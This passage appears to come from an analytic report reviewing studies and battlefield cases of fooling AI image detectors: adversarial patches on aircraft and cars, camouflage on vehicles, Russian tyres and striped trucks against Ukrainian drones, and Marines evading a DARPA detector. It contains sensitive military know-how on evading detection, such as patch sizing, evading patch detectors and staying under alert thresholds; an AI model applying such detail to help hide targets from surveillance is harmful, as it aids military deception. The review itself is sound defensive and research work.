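The earliest of these studies, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020), took place entirely on a computer. The researchers wanted to hide aircraft, which are hard to cover with a camouflage net. They came mainly from TNO, a Dutch research institute, and included Dutch defence ministry staff. They designed patches to fool YOLOv2, an early member of a widely used family of fast detectors. They used 2,200 images from satellites and Google Earth to compute the patches and another 850 to test them.

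Any object laid on an aircraft hides part of it, so the team also tested patches of random colours. The table gives the detector's average precision, the same kind of score as in RAND's radar test but for aircraft alone. The team treated whatever the detector found in the unaltered images as correct, so the score without a patch is 100 by definition.

| Size of patch, as a share of the width and height of the box round the aircraft | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
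|---|---|---|
| One fifth, on the aircraft | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| One tenth, on the aircraft | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| One fifth, beside the aircraft | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The larger patch hid almost every aircraft, but about half of the effect came from simply covering the aircraft. The smaller patch is more impressive because a random pattern of the same size had little effect. It covers only 1% of the bounding box, or a square about 1.5 metres wide on a fighter 15 metres long. Splitting about the same area between two patches worked no better. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to have a similar effect on a real aircraft, but they did not print one.

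They had also chosen a detector that was easy to fool. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022) computed patches on ten detectors and tested each patch on all ten, again with aircraft in overhead images. The table shows the average precision of four of the detectors when the patches were present. Swin is a transformer, a more recent design than the others.

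| Patch on the aircraft, computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5x | Faster R-CNN | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 6 | 78 | 69 | 86 |
| YOLOv5x | 9 | 74 | 55 | 84 |
| Faster R-CNN | 14 | 85 | 33 | 80 |
| Swin | 66 | 86 | 30 | 74 |
| Random pattern | 94 | 97 | 81 | 89 |

YOLOv2 did worse than the other three detectors under most of the patches, whichever detector the attacker had used to compute them. YOLOv5x and Swin scored at least 74 even when the attacker had a full copy of them. In this test, the defender's choice of detector mattered more than the attacker's knowledge of it. A patch computed on Swin lowered Faster R-CNN's score slightly more than a patch computed on Faster R-CNN itself.

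Lian and colleagues also tested patches placed next to the aircraft, so that nothing has to be attached to the planes themselves. These were less effective than patches on the aircraft against YOLOv2, as TNO also found, but more effective against YOLOv5x and Swin, whose scores fell to 63 and 58. The team did not test random patterns beside the aircraft, and it ran its physical tests at a reduced scale.

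### Paper on real cars

Du and colleagues tested full-size printed patches against YOLOv3, which they had retrained on about 20,000 overhead images of cars. They chose two sites: a side street seen from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park seen from a drone at 60 metres. They computed a separate patch for each site from photographs taken there. The patch for a car's roof measured 1.19 by 0.84 metres. For the side street they also made three paper strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, which lay on the ground so that a driver could park between them.

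The table shows the average confidence score with the patch as a percentage of the score without it. Ranges appear where the team filmed the car several times, in sun or shade and with the car still or moving.

| Place | Car | Patch | Confidence left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | Grey | Roof | 25–34 |
| Side street | White | Roof | 20–29 |
| Side street | Grey | Strips on the ground | 43 |
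| Side street | White | Strips on the ground | 75 |
| Car park | Blue | Roof | 21 |
| Car park | Grey | Roof | 51 |
| Car park | White | Roof | 75 |

A patch hides a car only if it lowers the detector's score below the system's reporting threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the system reports anything above 0.5, a patch that leaves 75% of the score lowers it to about 0.68, and the system still reports the car. A patch that leaves 30% lowers it to 0.27, which hides the car.

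The team did not print a random pattern for comparison, so some of the drop may come from just covering the roof. In their digital tests, a random roof pattern lowered confidence by 29% in the side street and 51% in the car park. Two of the three printed patches in the car park did no better than the random pattern. The printed roof patches in the side street did much better, lowering confidence by 66–80%, and are the most convincing evidence in the study.

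The blue car in the car park seems to be weaker evidence for the attack, because the team filmed it in shade and the other two in sun, and its score was lower to begin with. The trial used three cars, one detector that the team had full access to, and patches computed for the exact spot where they were tested.

### A Jeep in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the RAND trial, for which the team hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving round a property in the Mojave desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, an older and slower kind of detector. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the team had retrained the others on satellite images, aerial images of cars, and drone photographs of a military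 truck.

The patches worked well when the team used software to paste them into images. The detector retrained on drone photographs scored 71 both on clean images and on images with a random pattern, but 14 with a computed patch 160 pixels wide and 2 with one 320 pixels wide.

The team then printed patches on paper 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, fixed some to the roof of the Jeep and laid others along its route. They found no frame of drone video in which a patch worked as intended, and called the printed attacks "entirely ineffective". The limit of about 100 feet comes from RAND's main report, whose assessment of the patches is slightly more favourable.

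The team looked for a mistake in the printing or set-up. In close-up phone pictures, the printed patches confused the detector, which reported several objects inside them. In a phone picture of the whole Jeep with patches attached, they did not confuse it. Patches digitally pasted into the desert footage also worked, so the desert was not the problem.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the problem was scale, and the patch sizes support this. The satellite images used to compute some of the patches show 30 centimetres of ground per pixel. A patch 160 pixels wide in such an image represents a square 48 metres across, but the team printed it at 1.2 metres, about one-fortieth of that width.

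The drone video had the same problem. A 1.2-metre sheet would fill 160 pixels of a 1,920-pixel-wide frame only if the frame showed about 15 metres of ground. If the frame showed 100 metres, the sheet would be about 23 pixels wide, a seventh of the size the team computed it for.

These patches were also very sensitive to size. When the team shrank a digital patch to 89.5% of its original size, the effect disappeared. They designed only one patch to work at varying sizes, from half to double the original. It did no better outdoors, though the one-seventh scale there was far outside that range.

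Even a working patch would not have hidden the Jeep. The team used an attack that increases every kind of detector error. It tends to produce false detections inside the patch while suppressing detections elsewhere. On the Jeep's roof, it would have replaced one detection with several in the same place. The team knew this and attached the patch to the Jeep to film it against many backgrounds.

The trial shows that a patch that works on a computer can fail completely outdoors, and that getting the size right is a serious practical problem. It is weaker evidence for the team's broader conclusion that such attacks currently pose no serious threat to overhead detectors. The team acknowledges that it tested one type of attack on a small budget and judged some of the results by eye.

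### How many pixels the patch fills

Altitude matters mainly because it reduces the number of pixels the patch covers, and a longer lens or a sharper camera can make up for it. An attacker therefore has to guess which camera will be used as well as which detector. Long and colleagues' foam board, which was almost exactly the size of RAND's sheets, worked at up to about 100 metres. Together with the test on the Adelaide side street, this is good evidence that a patch about a metre wide can work outdoors at short range.

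In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, a 1.2-metre patch would cover only 4 by 4 pixels, which leaves little room for a pattern.

Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, considered roof patches like those of Du and colleagues too small for their simulated images, which had a resolution of 12.5 centimetres per pixel. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery*, they instead covered the whole vehicle with camouflage computed against three detectors at once, then added restrictions to make it easier to apply to a real car.

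The table shows the share of previously detected cars that the detectors missed, minus the share they newly found. The team computed the camouflage with simple graphics software and then tested it again with Blender, a more realistic program.

| Camouflage | Simple graphics (%) | Blender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computed, no restrictions | 96 | 70 |
| Blocks about 15 cm wide | 95 | 64 |
| Windows left clear | 76 | 44 |
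| Five colours taken from the background | 37 | 56 |
| All three restrictions | 13 | 45 |
| Random pattern, no restrictions | 1 | 16 |

Painting in large blocks weakens the camouflage only a little, because a camera at this resolution cannot pick up finer detail. Leaving the windows clear weakens it much more. With all three restrictions, the camouflage hid 45% of the cars in Blender, against 20% for a random pattern of blocks in the same five colours. That is a useful advantage, but more than half the cars were still detected, even though the attackers had access to the detectors.

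The team also tried adding solid shapes to the bodywork. In Blender simulations, the shapes alone, without any paint, hid 79% of the cars, but they stuck out by up to 40% of the car's width, and the team considers them impractical.

### A pattern laid over the whole video

TNO returned to the subject in 2024 with an attack that works at ranges of several kilometres but is digital rather than printed or painted. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf added a faint pattern to every frame of a video, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. To do this in practice, an attacker would need access to the camera or its video stream, and a copy of the detector to compute the pattern.

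The team used recordings of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and two civilian cars, driving in circles 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the camera. A pattern computed only from daytime infrared video shot at 1,500 metres lowered YOLOv3's average score at the other distances from 55 to 7. Random noise of the same strength left the score at 55.

The team also computed patterns on two vehicles, the BMP-2 and an SUV, and tested them on the other seven. The score fell by 97% in daytime infrared, 87% in nighttime infrared and 75% in visible light.

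Comparing these ranges with the much shorter ones in the patch trials is misleading, because the pattern added to the image keeps its full size and strength however far away the vehicle is. Anything painted on a vehicle takes up fewer pixels as the distance grows, which is why RAND's paper sheets failed. The added pattern also contains fine detail that a lens would normally blur, so an attacker could not simply reproduce it on the vehicle.

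The attack also depended heavily on matching the pattern to the camera. The pattern for daytime infrared lowered the score by only 39% at night and 29% in visible light, and the pattern for visible light lowered the infrared scores by 7% or less. The team had trained a separate detector for each kind of video, so these figures reflect changes in both camera and detector. They concede that military security makes the attack unlikely, and study it as a worst case.

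### On the roof or on the ground, in sun or rain

In digital tests, the strips around a car worked better than the roof patch. For the side street, Du and colleagues measured an average fall in detector confidence of 81% with the strips and 71% with the roof patch. Woo and Lee repeated the digital tests with the same kind of detector and measured 86% and 73%. In tests of the printed versions, the roof patch worked better than the strips.

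Woo and Lee offer a plausible explanation. The strips work by changing the car's surroundings, so they depend on their exact position relative to the car, which software can control perfectly but a person laying out printed strips cannot. A roof patch moves with the car and stays in view. However, the figures for printed strips come from only two parked cars in the sun. Woo and Lee report no printed-patch results of their own, only those of Du and colleagues, whom they cite.

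Woo and Lee also tested a random roof pattern digitally. The detector scored 56 on clean images, 20 with the random pattern and 6 with a computed one. Covering the roof with any pattern therefore accounted for most of the drop, although the computed pattern removed most of the remaining score.

Du and colleagues found that patches worked less well when computed with simulated rain, snow and fog, which change the colours that reach the camera. Even on test images with simulated weather, roof patches for the side street lowered the detector's confidence by 62% when computed without weather and by 56% when computed with it. Woo and Lee reached the same conclusion in their own tests, and suggest that the weather effects blur the patch during the computation and give the program inconsistent directions.

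But in all six comparisons of average precision, the patches computed with simulated weather lowered the detector's score further than those computed without it, for example to 4 instead of 6 for the roof patch in clear conditions. Average precision matters more to an attacker because it depends on which cars the detector finds, so the case against weather training is weak. Simulated weather also lowered the score on cars without patches from 56 to 34, which suggests that a vehicle in fog may not need a patch to avoid detection. Du and colleagues filmed their printed patches only in sun and shade.

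### Detecting the patch itself

A brightly coloured patch on a car roof looks unusual from the air, so a defender can train software to look for it. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, pasted ten patches from earlier studies, including TNO's aircraft patches, into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. The detector scored 0.999 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both misses and false alarms. A defender could run such a patch detector alongside the ordinary one, and those patches would then reveal the aircraft they were meant to hide.

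Van Etten then tried to make patches that would escape this check. He computed 24 patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images, and made most of them partly transparent. On average they reduced the vehicle detector's F1 score from 0.55 to 0.38, but the patch detector found the patches with a score of 0.68, which is 24% higher than the vehicle detector's score without patches. Larger and more opaque patches hid the vehicles better but were easier to find.

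Two black-and-white patches escaped the patch detector. One of them reduced the vehicle detector's score to 0.25, the lowest of all 24 patches, while the patch detector scored only 0.13 on it. It escaped even though it was fully opaque and covered a quarter of the vehicle's area. Van Etten thinks this was because it looked very different from the ten patches used to train the patch detector. Once someone had noticed the patch, the defender could add it to the training set, but the attacker could then compute another. Van Etten leaves open how many patches a defender would need for reliable protection. All of these tests were digital.

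A patch also has to go unnoticed by people who look at the image. The TNO team tried making its small aircraft patch less colourful, but the patch then lost much of its effect. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, got a better result by alternating between steps that make the patch more deceptive and steps that bring its colours closer to the part of the picture it covers. Their best patch lowered Faster R-CNN's score on aircraft from 100 to 7, the same drop an ordinary computed patch caused, but its colours differed about a third less from the picture underneath.

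They tested the method on only five photographs, with a separate patch for each, and did not print any of the patches. A patch matched to one photograph may stand out when the aircraft moves or the light changes. When they gave three quarters of the steps to matching the colours, the patch blended in much better, but the detector's score rose to 68, about the same as with a plain white square.

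## Tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks in the war in Ukraine

Unlike the Adelaide and RAND teams, soldiers seldom have a copy of the detector they want to fool. In August 2023 Russian crews began laying old tyres on the bombers at Engels-2, an air base in southern Russia, and in May 2026 Russian supply trucks appeared in black-and-white stripes. Both disguises seem to have been improvised, mostly by guesswork, since there is no sign that anyone used a model to design them. Photographs document them well, but there is very little evidence of how they affected Ukrainian weapons.

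### Tyres at Engels-2

In September 2023, The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reported that at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 bombers had tyres on top of the fuselage. Some of the Tu-95s also had tyres along their wings. Their base is about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border, and bombers from there launch cruise missiles at Ukraine.

Some observers thought the tyres were armour. The Aviationist's *Satellite Imagery Shows Russian Tu-95 Bomber Covered With Car Tires* (2023) reported suggestions that a small drone might bounce off the rubber and explode further away, or that the tyres might keep fragments out of the fuel tanks in the wings. But tyres have holes, and a drone can explode underneath a wing. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian forces are using car tires to try and protect Tu-95 bombers* (2023) relayed a concern from the Ukrainian site Militarnyi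 that burning tyres are hard to put out.

The War Zone, an American defence news site, thought it more likely that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that recognise their targets from a stored picture. Its main evidence was timing. On 23 August Ukraine had used its Neptune missile, originally built to sink ships, against a target on land for the first time. No tyres had appeared when Ukrainian drones hit Engels-2 in December 2022.

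The Aviationist linked the tyres to a different event, a drone attack at Pskov that destroyed two transport aircraft. That attack came on the night of 29–30 August, but a satellite photograph from 28 August already shows tyres on a Tu-95, so it cannot have been the cause. The War Zone's Neptune explanation fits the dates better, but it would mean that Russia was preparing for an attack Ukraine could not yet carry out. The missile's reported range was about 250 miles, too short to reach Engels-2 without modifications. Ukraine also had British and French missiles with similar seekers, but at the time it was not allowed to fire them into Russia.

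The War Zone's later report, *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*, notes that whoever posted the picture of the aircraft asked for light shelters or canopies instead of hardened ones. The War Zone read this as a wish to hide the aircraft from sensors, but a light canopy can also set off a small drone before it reaches the wing, so the request fits either explanation.

### How a seeker matches pictures

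A Ukrainian official told The War Zone that the land version of Neptune flies to a set location by GPS. An infrared camera then searches for the target and compares its image with a picture loaded before launch. Missiles of this type generally abort the attack if they find no match.

A simplified example shows how tyres could affect the comparison. Suppose the stored picture is a grid of 100 squares, each marked warm or cool. The aircraft covers 40 squares and the concrete around it covers the other 60. The seeker lays this grid over every position in its live image and counts the squares that match. Over the real aircraft, 95 match and noise makes the other five differ. The seeker attacks if at least 80 match.

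If the crew puts tyres on half of the aircraft, 20 squares change from warm to cool or from cool to warm. The number of matching squares falls to about 77, below the threshold of 80, so the missile doesn't attack. Its designers could lower the threshold to 70, but the seeker would then mistake other things for the aircraft more often. If each square on other ground were equally likely to match or not, the seeker would count at least 80 matches at about one position in two billion, and at least 70 at about one in 25,000. Real ground is not random, and a fuel truck or a second aircraft would match much more often.

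This seeker was not trained on examples, so Ukraine would not have to retrain it. Ukraine could instead load a new satellite picture that includes the tyres. Russia could still partly defeat this, because its crews must remove the tyres before each flight and are unlikely to put them back in the same pattern.

Tyres would hardly affect another kind of matching. Espreso, quoting the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, describes missiles such as the American Tomahawk that work out their own position by comparing the ground below them with a stored picture. Such a missile can recognise the runway and then fly to the coordinates of a parking space. Defense Express points out that strategic bombers do not move every hour, so the aircraft may well still be there.

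The War Zone later reported that Russia had also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to draw missiles away from the real ones. These decoys rely on the opposite error, a false match. An outline may look right to an ordinary camera, but to fool an infrared one it has to differ from the concrete in temperature or emissivity, as an aircraft would.

### What Schuyler Moore said

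At a panel in Washington on 13 September 2024, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that when a computer looks for a plane from above and there are tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called this the "classic unclassified example". The think tank CSIS published the transcript as *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024).

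The same day, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented the remark as American confirmation of Russia's purpose. Other outlets have since repeated this claim, which goes further than the transcript. Moore was explaining why soldiers should be able to retrain their own software, and she did not name Russia in the passage. Her command covers the Middle East and Central Asia, so Engels-2 was not her responsibility.

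Moore was also talking about a different technology. A computer-vision model learns from many labelled images, whereas the seeker in the Neptune theory compares one stored picture with the scene. Tyres might confuse either, but evidence that they confuse one does not show that they confuse the other. Moore gave no figures for how often models failed. Her remark is good evidence that American officials knew of the weakness in their own software, but weak evidence about what Russia intended or achieved.

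### The raid of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with more than 100 small drones, which it had smuggled into Russia and launched from adapted shipping containers. According to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), the SBU targeted five bases and damaged or destroyed aircraft at four of them. The attack on the fifth, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way. The SBU says it hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed.

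*We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (Hancock, 2025) examines four minutes of video that the SBU released. The footage shows drones closing in on aircraft with tyres on their wings, including an An-12 transport. In two clips, drones land on the radar domes of a pair of A-50 radar aircraft parked side by side, one with tyres on its wings and the other with what look like sandbags. The picture then cuts out, so the video does not show how badly the drones damaged the aircraft.

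The tyres did not keep these drones away, but the raid is weak evidence about whether tyres confuse software, because people helped steer the drones. Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes* (2025) quotes an SBU statement that the drones combined AI with manual control, and that some switched modes after losing their signal. A pilot watching the video can recognise a bomber under the tyres. The SBU has not said which aircraft were struck by drones under automatic control.

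The SBU also chose which clips to release, and they show drones that had reached their targets. A drone under automatic control that failed to recognise a bomber because of the tyres on it would probably not appear in the footage. Measuring the effect would require a list of the aircraft that drones approached, showing whether each had tyres on it, who or what was steering the drone, and whether the drone hit. No such list is public.

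The footage is also weak evidence for or against the armour theory. The drones landed on the A-50s' domes, while the tyres were on the wings. Drones aimed at the wings of Tu-95s, but judging whether tyres helped would require comparing the damage with that on similar bombers without tyres.

Russia responded by moving its bombers further away. The Insider reports that Ukrainka, in the Far East, became the main base for the Tu-95s and that some Tu-160s went to Chukotka and Kamchatka. Russia plainly did not think tyres were enough protection, though its aircraft still return to Engels-2 for servicing.

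### Stripes on the supply roads

By spring 2026, Ukraine was attacking Russian supply trucks far behind the front. One of its main weapons was the Hornet, an American-made drone with a two-metre wingspan. It costs $6,000, can carry 4.5 kilograms and has a range of more than 100 kilometres, according to *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 article reprinted by Modern Ghana. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* reports that the drone usually flies along roads at up to 200 metres.

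In late May, pictures of oddly painted Russian trucks began to circulate. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified two patterns on Ural and KAMAZ trucks: roughly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both cover most of the vehicle, including the wheels.

The patterns resemble the "dazzle" paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Dazzle was meant to make a submarine crew misjudge a ship's course and speed, so that the torpedo would miss. A drone that corrects its aim until impact has much less need to predict where a truck is going, so if the stripes help a truck, they probably do so by preventing recognition.

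How much the stripes could help depends on what the Hornet drone's software does, and accounts differ. Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026) says the drone finds a target and steers into it by itself. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, says an operator picks an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then finishes the attack. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

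During the search, paint might stop the software from flagging a truck, and an operator watching several drones at once may then never look at it. During the final approach, the software only has to follow an object that someone has already chosen. It doesn't need to recognise the object as a truck, and strong contrast may even make the object easier to follow. Newdick also thinks the paint is meant for the search. But a Russian blogger described the Hornet's AI as working in the last phase of the flight. If it works only then, it does little recognition that the stripes could disrupt.

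### Paint as an unfamiliar input

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the tactic may be more effective than many people realise. He told RFE/RL that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the images the model learned from. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his Radionavigation Laboratory, adds that models often rely on very specific features of an object and can fail when those features are missing.

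Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, told RFE/RL that a model trained on pictures of Russian vehicles could easily come to depend on features such as forest green paint or the letter Z, which Russia uses as a war symbol. He expects the new patterns to affect the detector's performance if they are missing from the training images.

Both accounts are plausible, but neither man reports a test on a Ukrainian model, and a model can still classify an unfamiliar input correctly. The most comparable measurements come from simulations by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, in which random patterns hid at most a fifth of the cars. Stripes on a truck might work better or worse, since the vehicles, viewing angles and models differ.

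Distance also limits the effect. Suppose a truck is 8 metres long, its stripes are 25 centimetres wide, and the drone's camera has a 60-degree view and an image 1,280 pixels wide. Seen from the side at about 550 metres, the truck spans 16 pixels, so each pixel covers one light and one dark stripe, which blur into grey. Beyond that distance, the truck appears grey instead of the expected green, and the stripes become visible only at closer range. A Hornet at its reported strike speed of 200 kilometres an hour would cover those 550 metres in about ten seconds. With a longer lens, the stripes would be visible much earlier.

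Ukraine could set its software to accept anything roughly shaped like a truck, but civilians drive on the same roads. De Cubber gives the example of a model trained on military buses, which should not generalise to school buses. The more strictly developers confine a model to known military vehicles, the easier it may be to paint a vehicle so that the model no longer recognises it.

### People, heat and hunting the stripes

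Humphreys grants that a person can easily see through the disguise. A striped truck is more conspicuous to a human than a green one, so the paint makes sense only where drones rely mainly on software to find targets. This drawback matters less if Russia can jam the drone's radio link, because the operator then no longer sees the stripes. Paint and jamming would therefore work better together than either does alone. Jamming is one reason Ukraine uses AI-assisted drones, according to Euromaidan Press.

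Thermal imaging is a second difficulty. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), another France 24 reprint, quotes Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares. She says dazzle paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging, because it does not change how a vehicle looks in infrared.

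She is probably right about a truck with a hot engine at night. In sunshine her claim is too strong, because dark and light stripes would also make a heat pattern, as the print by Long and colleagues did. But Long and colleagues computed their pattern, and whoever painted the trucks probably did not. Nick Reynolds, of the British defence institute RUSI, says the outcome will depend on how the drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint also reduces the vehicle's heat signature.

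The stripes could also make a truck easier to find. Newdick suggests that Ukraine could train a drone to look for them, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any striped vehicle would be presumed hostile. Van Etten's patch detector worked on the same principle. But Marijan warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. Russia could also exploit such training by painting stripes on wrecks and sheets of plywood to make cheap decoys.

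Even a Russian blogger who reported the paint thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms, and added that only combat would show whether it did. Nobody has published combat results that would settle the question, such as strike rates for disguised and plain vehicles. Pictures of burnt-out striped trucks would not be enough, because the share of destroyed trucks with stripes is hard to interpret without knowing how common stripes are among all the trucks on the road. If one truck in twenty on a road has stripes, and so does one in twenty of the trucks destroyed there, the paint has made no apparent difference.

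### Six months of retraining, undone the next day

Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly. He says Ukraine would need to retrain its model on thousands of images of painted trucks, and Russia could then change the paint, forcing Ukraine to retrain it again. Moore made a similar argument about tyres two years earlier. If it takes six months to teach a model about tyres, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day, and the model will fail again. The Americans, he argued, would spend an enormous amount of time on computer vision for very little gain.

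How often the model is out of date, meaning that it has not learned the current disguise, depends on the time *R* it takes to update the model and the time *C* between changes of disguise. If *R* is shorter than *C*, the model is out of date for a fraction *R/C* of the time. If *R* is longer, it is always out of date. For example, if the enemy changes its disguise every 60 days, a model that takes a week to retrain is out of date about 12% of the time, while one that takes six months never catches up.

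Moore therefore wanted to make *R* smaller. Her command was about to test whether soldiers could label new images and retrain a model without engineers beside them. About 100 companies applied and five were accepted. Users were to grade their products mainly on ease of use. Moore presented this as a hypothesis that might be wrong. The panel's host, Gregory Allen, cited a colleague who studies the war in Ukraine and believes models there need to change every week because Russian tactics do.

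However, the comparison of one day with six months overstates the advantage of the side in disguise, because it assumes that each new disguise has nothing in common with the last. A model that has learned to find aircraft under tyres may also be better at finding them under sandbags, and learning the new disguise won't necessarily make it worse at the old one. Repainting a fleet of trucks also takes much longer than laying something on a parked aircraft. The Russians would have to decide when to repaint without knowing whether the current pattern has stopped working, or whether it ever worked.

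Ukraine doesn't have to wait for thousands of photographs, because developers can train such software quickly in a simulated environment, Newdick notes. They could cover a digital truck in thousands of random patterns before Russia tries any of them, which would make the model rely more on shape. He thinks it is unclear how well this would work against an endless supply of new patterns. In RAND's radar test, retraining restored almost all of the detector's accuracy, but that was against one known trick.

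The Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL in June 2026 that the Russians were constantly testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was "continuously adapting", but he would not give details. The swirling pattern may be a similar Russian adaptation, although Newdick had already seen both patterns by 1 June, too early for the swirls to be a response to retraining against the stripes. No public report since then describes a retrained model or how well drones performed against striped trucks.

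### Decoys meant for a classifier

A defender can also give the enemy's software something false to find, which RAND left out of its study. Maurin argues in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as the enemy commander.

His own experience was in deceiving people. In January 2025, at a command post near Pokrovsk, he needed to know who held a certain trench. He knew that the Russians were listening to the radio, so he pretended to be calling for help from inside the trench. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers come out of a bunker with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, and start checking the trench. He now knew that the Russians held it.

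Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He expects a new false signature to work best when the enemy first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as a fake. Humphreys describes the same limit for paint.

Decoys have a longer record in the air war. Russia sends cheap unarmed drones along with its armed ones. Each decoy carries a lens that returns a strong radar echo, so that Ukraine has to treat every drone as a threat. Maurin cites reports that such decoys made up half of the swarms and cost less than $10,000 each, whereas a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

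One of his tests of a good decoy is whether the enemy spends more on it than the deceiver did. The Russian drones easily pass this test when Ukraine fires those missiles at them. But Ukraine now also has the Sting, an interceptor drone that costs $2,500, and if one Sting can bring down a decoy worth several thousand dollars, Russia loses more than Ukraine does. These exchanges show that decoys can use up an enemy's weapons. They are not evidence about image classifiers, because the drones imitate a radar echo for an air defence system that includes people.

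Maurin argues that even a decoy the enemy rejects uses up some of its analysts' attention or its classifier's capacity. This is convincing for analysts, who can look at only so many images in a day. But a classifier needs almost no extra computing time to examine another object, so a decoy that it correctly rejects probably achieves very little unless a person has to check the answer.

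## Marines, moving vehicles and software that reads movement

The soldiers who painted Russian trucks had to guess what Ukraine's software had learned, but a squad of US Marines had a better idea of how to evade a detector because they had helped train it. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises his account. DARPA wanted software for its Squad X programme that could sense people approaching an infantry squad in a city. For six days, the Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, they tried to touch a robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded.

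Press accounts describe how five Marines evaded detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one stripped a fir tree and walked disguised as a tree. In PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, Phil Root of DARPA explains that the system had learned to detect people walking, and that a human would easily have seen through the tricks.

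The Marines knew that the detector had been trained only on people walking, so it would probably recognize little else as a person. They guessed this without any calculation. An enemy who had not posed for the training data could make a similar guess, because most pictures of soldiers show them upright.

The somersaults are the best evidence of a weakness in the software, because the men were in full view. The box hid the men under it, so the software may have had no visible person to detect. An alarm triggered by any movement would probably have detected the box, but it would also have gone off for passing dogs and windblown plastic bags.

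The story shows that this detector could fail completely against simple tricks, but it is weak evidence of how often. If each Marine counts as a separate trial, a detector that catches 31% of such approaches would miss all eight about one time in twenty. But the five Marines whose methods we know made only three attempts between them, and a detector that catches 63% of attempts would miss three in a row about as often. The accounts also don't include a detection rate for Marines who simply walked up to the robot that day, so we have no baseline for the disguises.

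The detector was trained on only six days of one squad walking about, and one trained on more varied pictures might well recognise a somersaulting man. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023.

### Reading a vehicle by how it moves

A moving box should attract attention even if it doesn't look like a person. Some software therefore analyzes tracks, which are lists of an object's positions at different times. It computes features of each track, such as average speed, the number of stops, the distance to other vehicles and how closely the route follows a usual one. A fixed rule or a trained classifier then uses these features to infer the type of vehicle, its likely purpose or its future path.

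In *Testing Effects of Potential Adversary Manipulations of Ship-Tracking Data* (2024), Rowe, Lipow and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School used software to identify types of civilian ship from tracking data. They built 15,590 tracks from one week of records in US coastal waters. Ferries run in parallel lines, fishing boats wander around their fishing grounds, and sailing boats zigzag. The software identified the type of ship with 83.1% accuracy, which rose to 93.9% when the team merged cargo ships and tankers, which behave alike, into one category. A ship's length was a stronger clue than its average speed, so movement was only part of the evidence.

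The team then altered the features at random and found some weaknesses in the classifiers. An opponent could probably do more harm than these random changes did, for the same reason that random noise had little effect in the worked example with 1,000 inputs.

Other software looks for suspicious behaviour. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) lists five kinds: leaving the usual route, unexpected activity, arriving late in port, two vessels coming close together, and entering a forbidden zone. Each needs a threshold, such as the distance at which two vessels count as close, and a captain who knows the threshold can stay just outside it.

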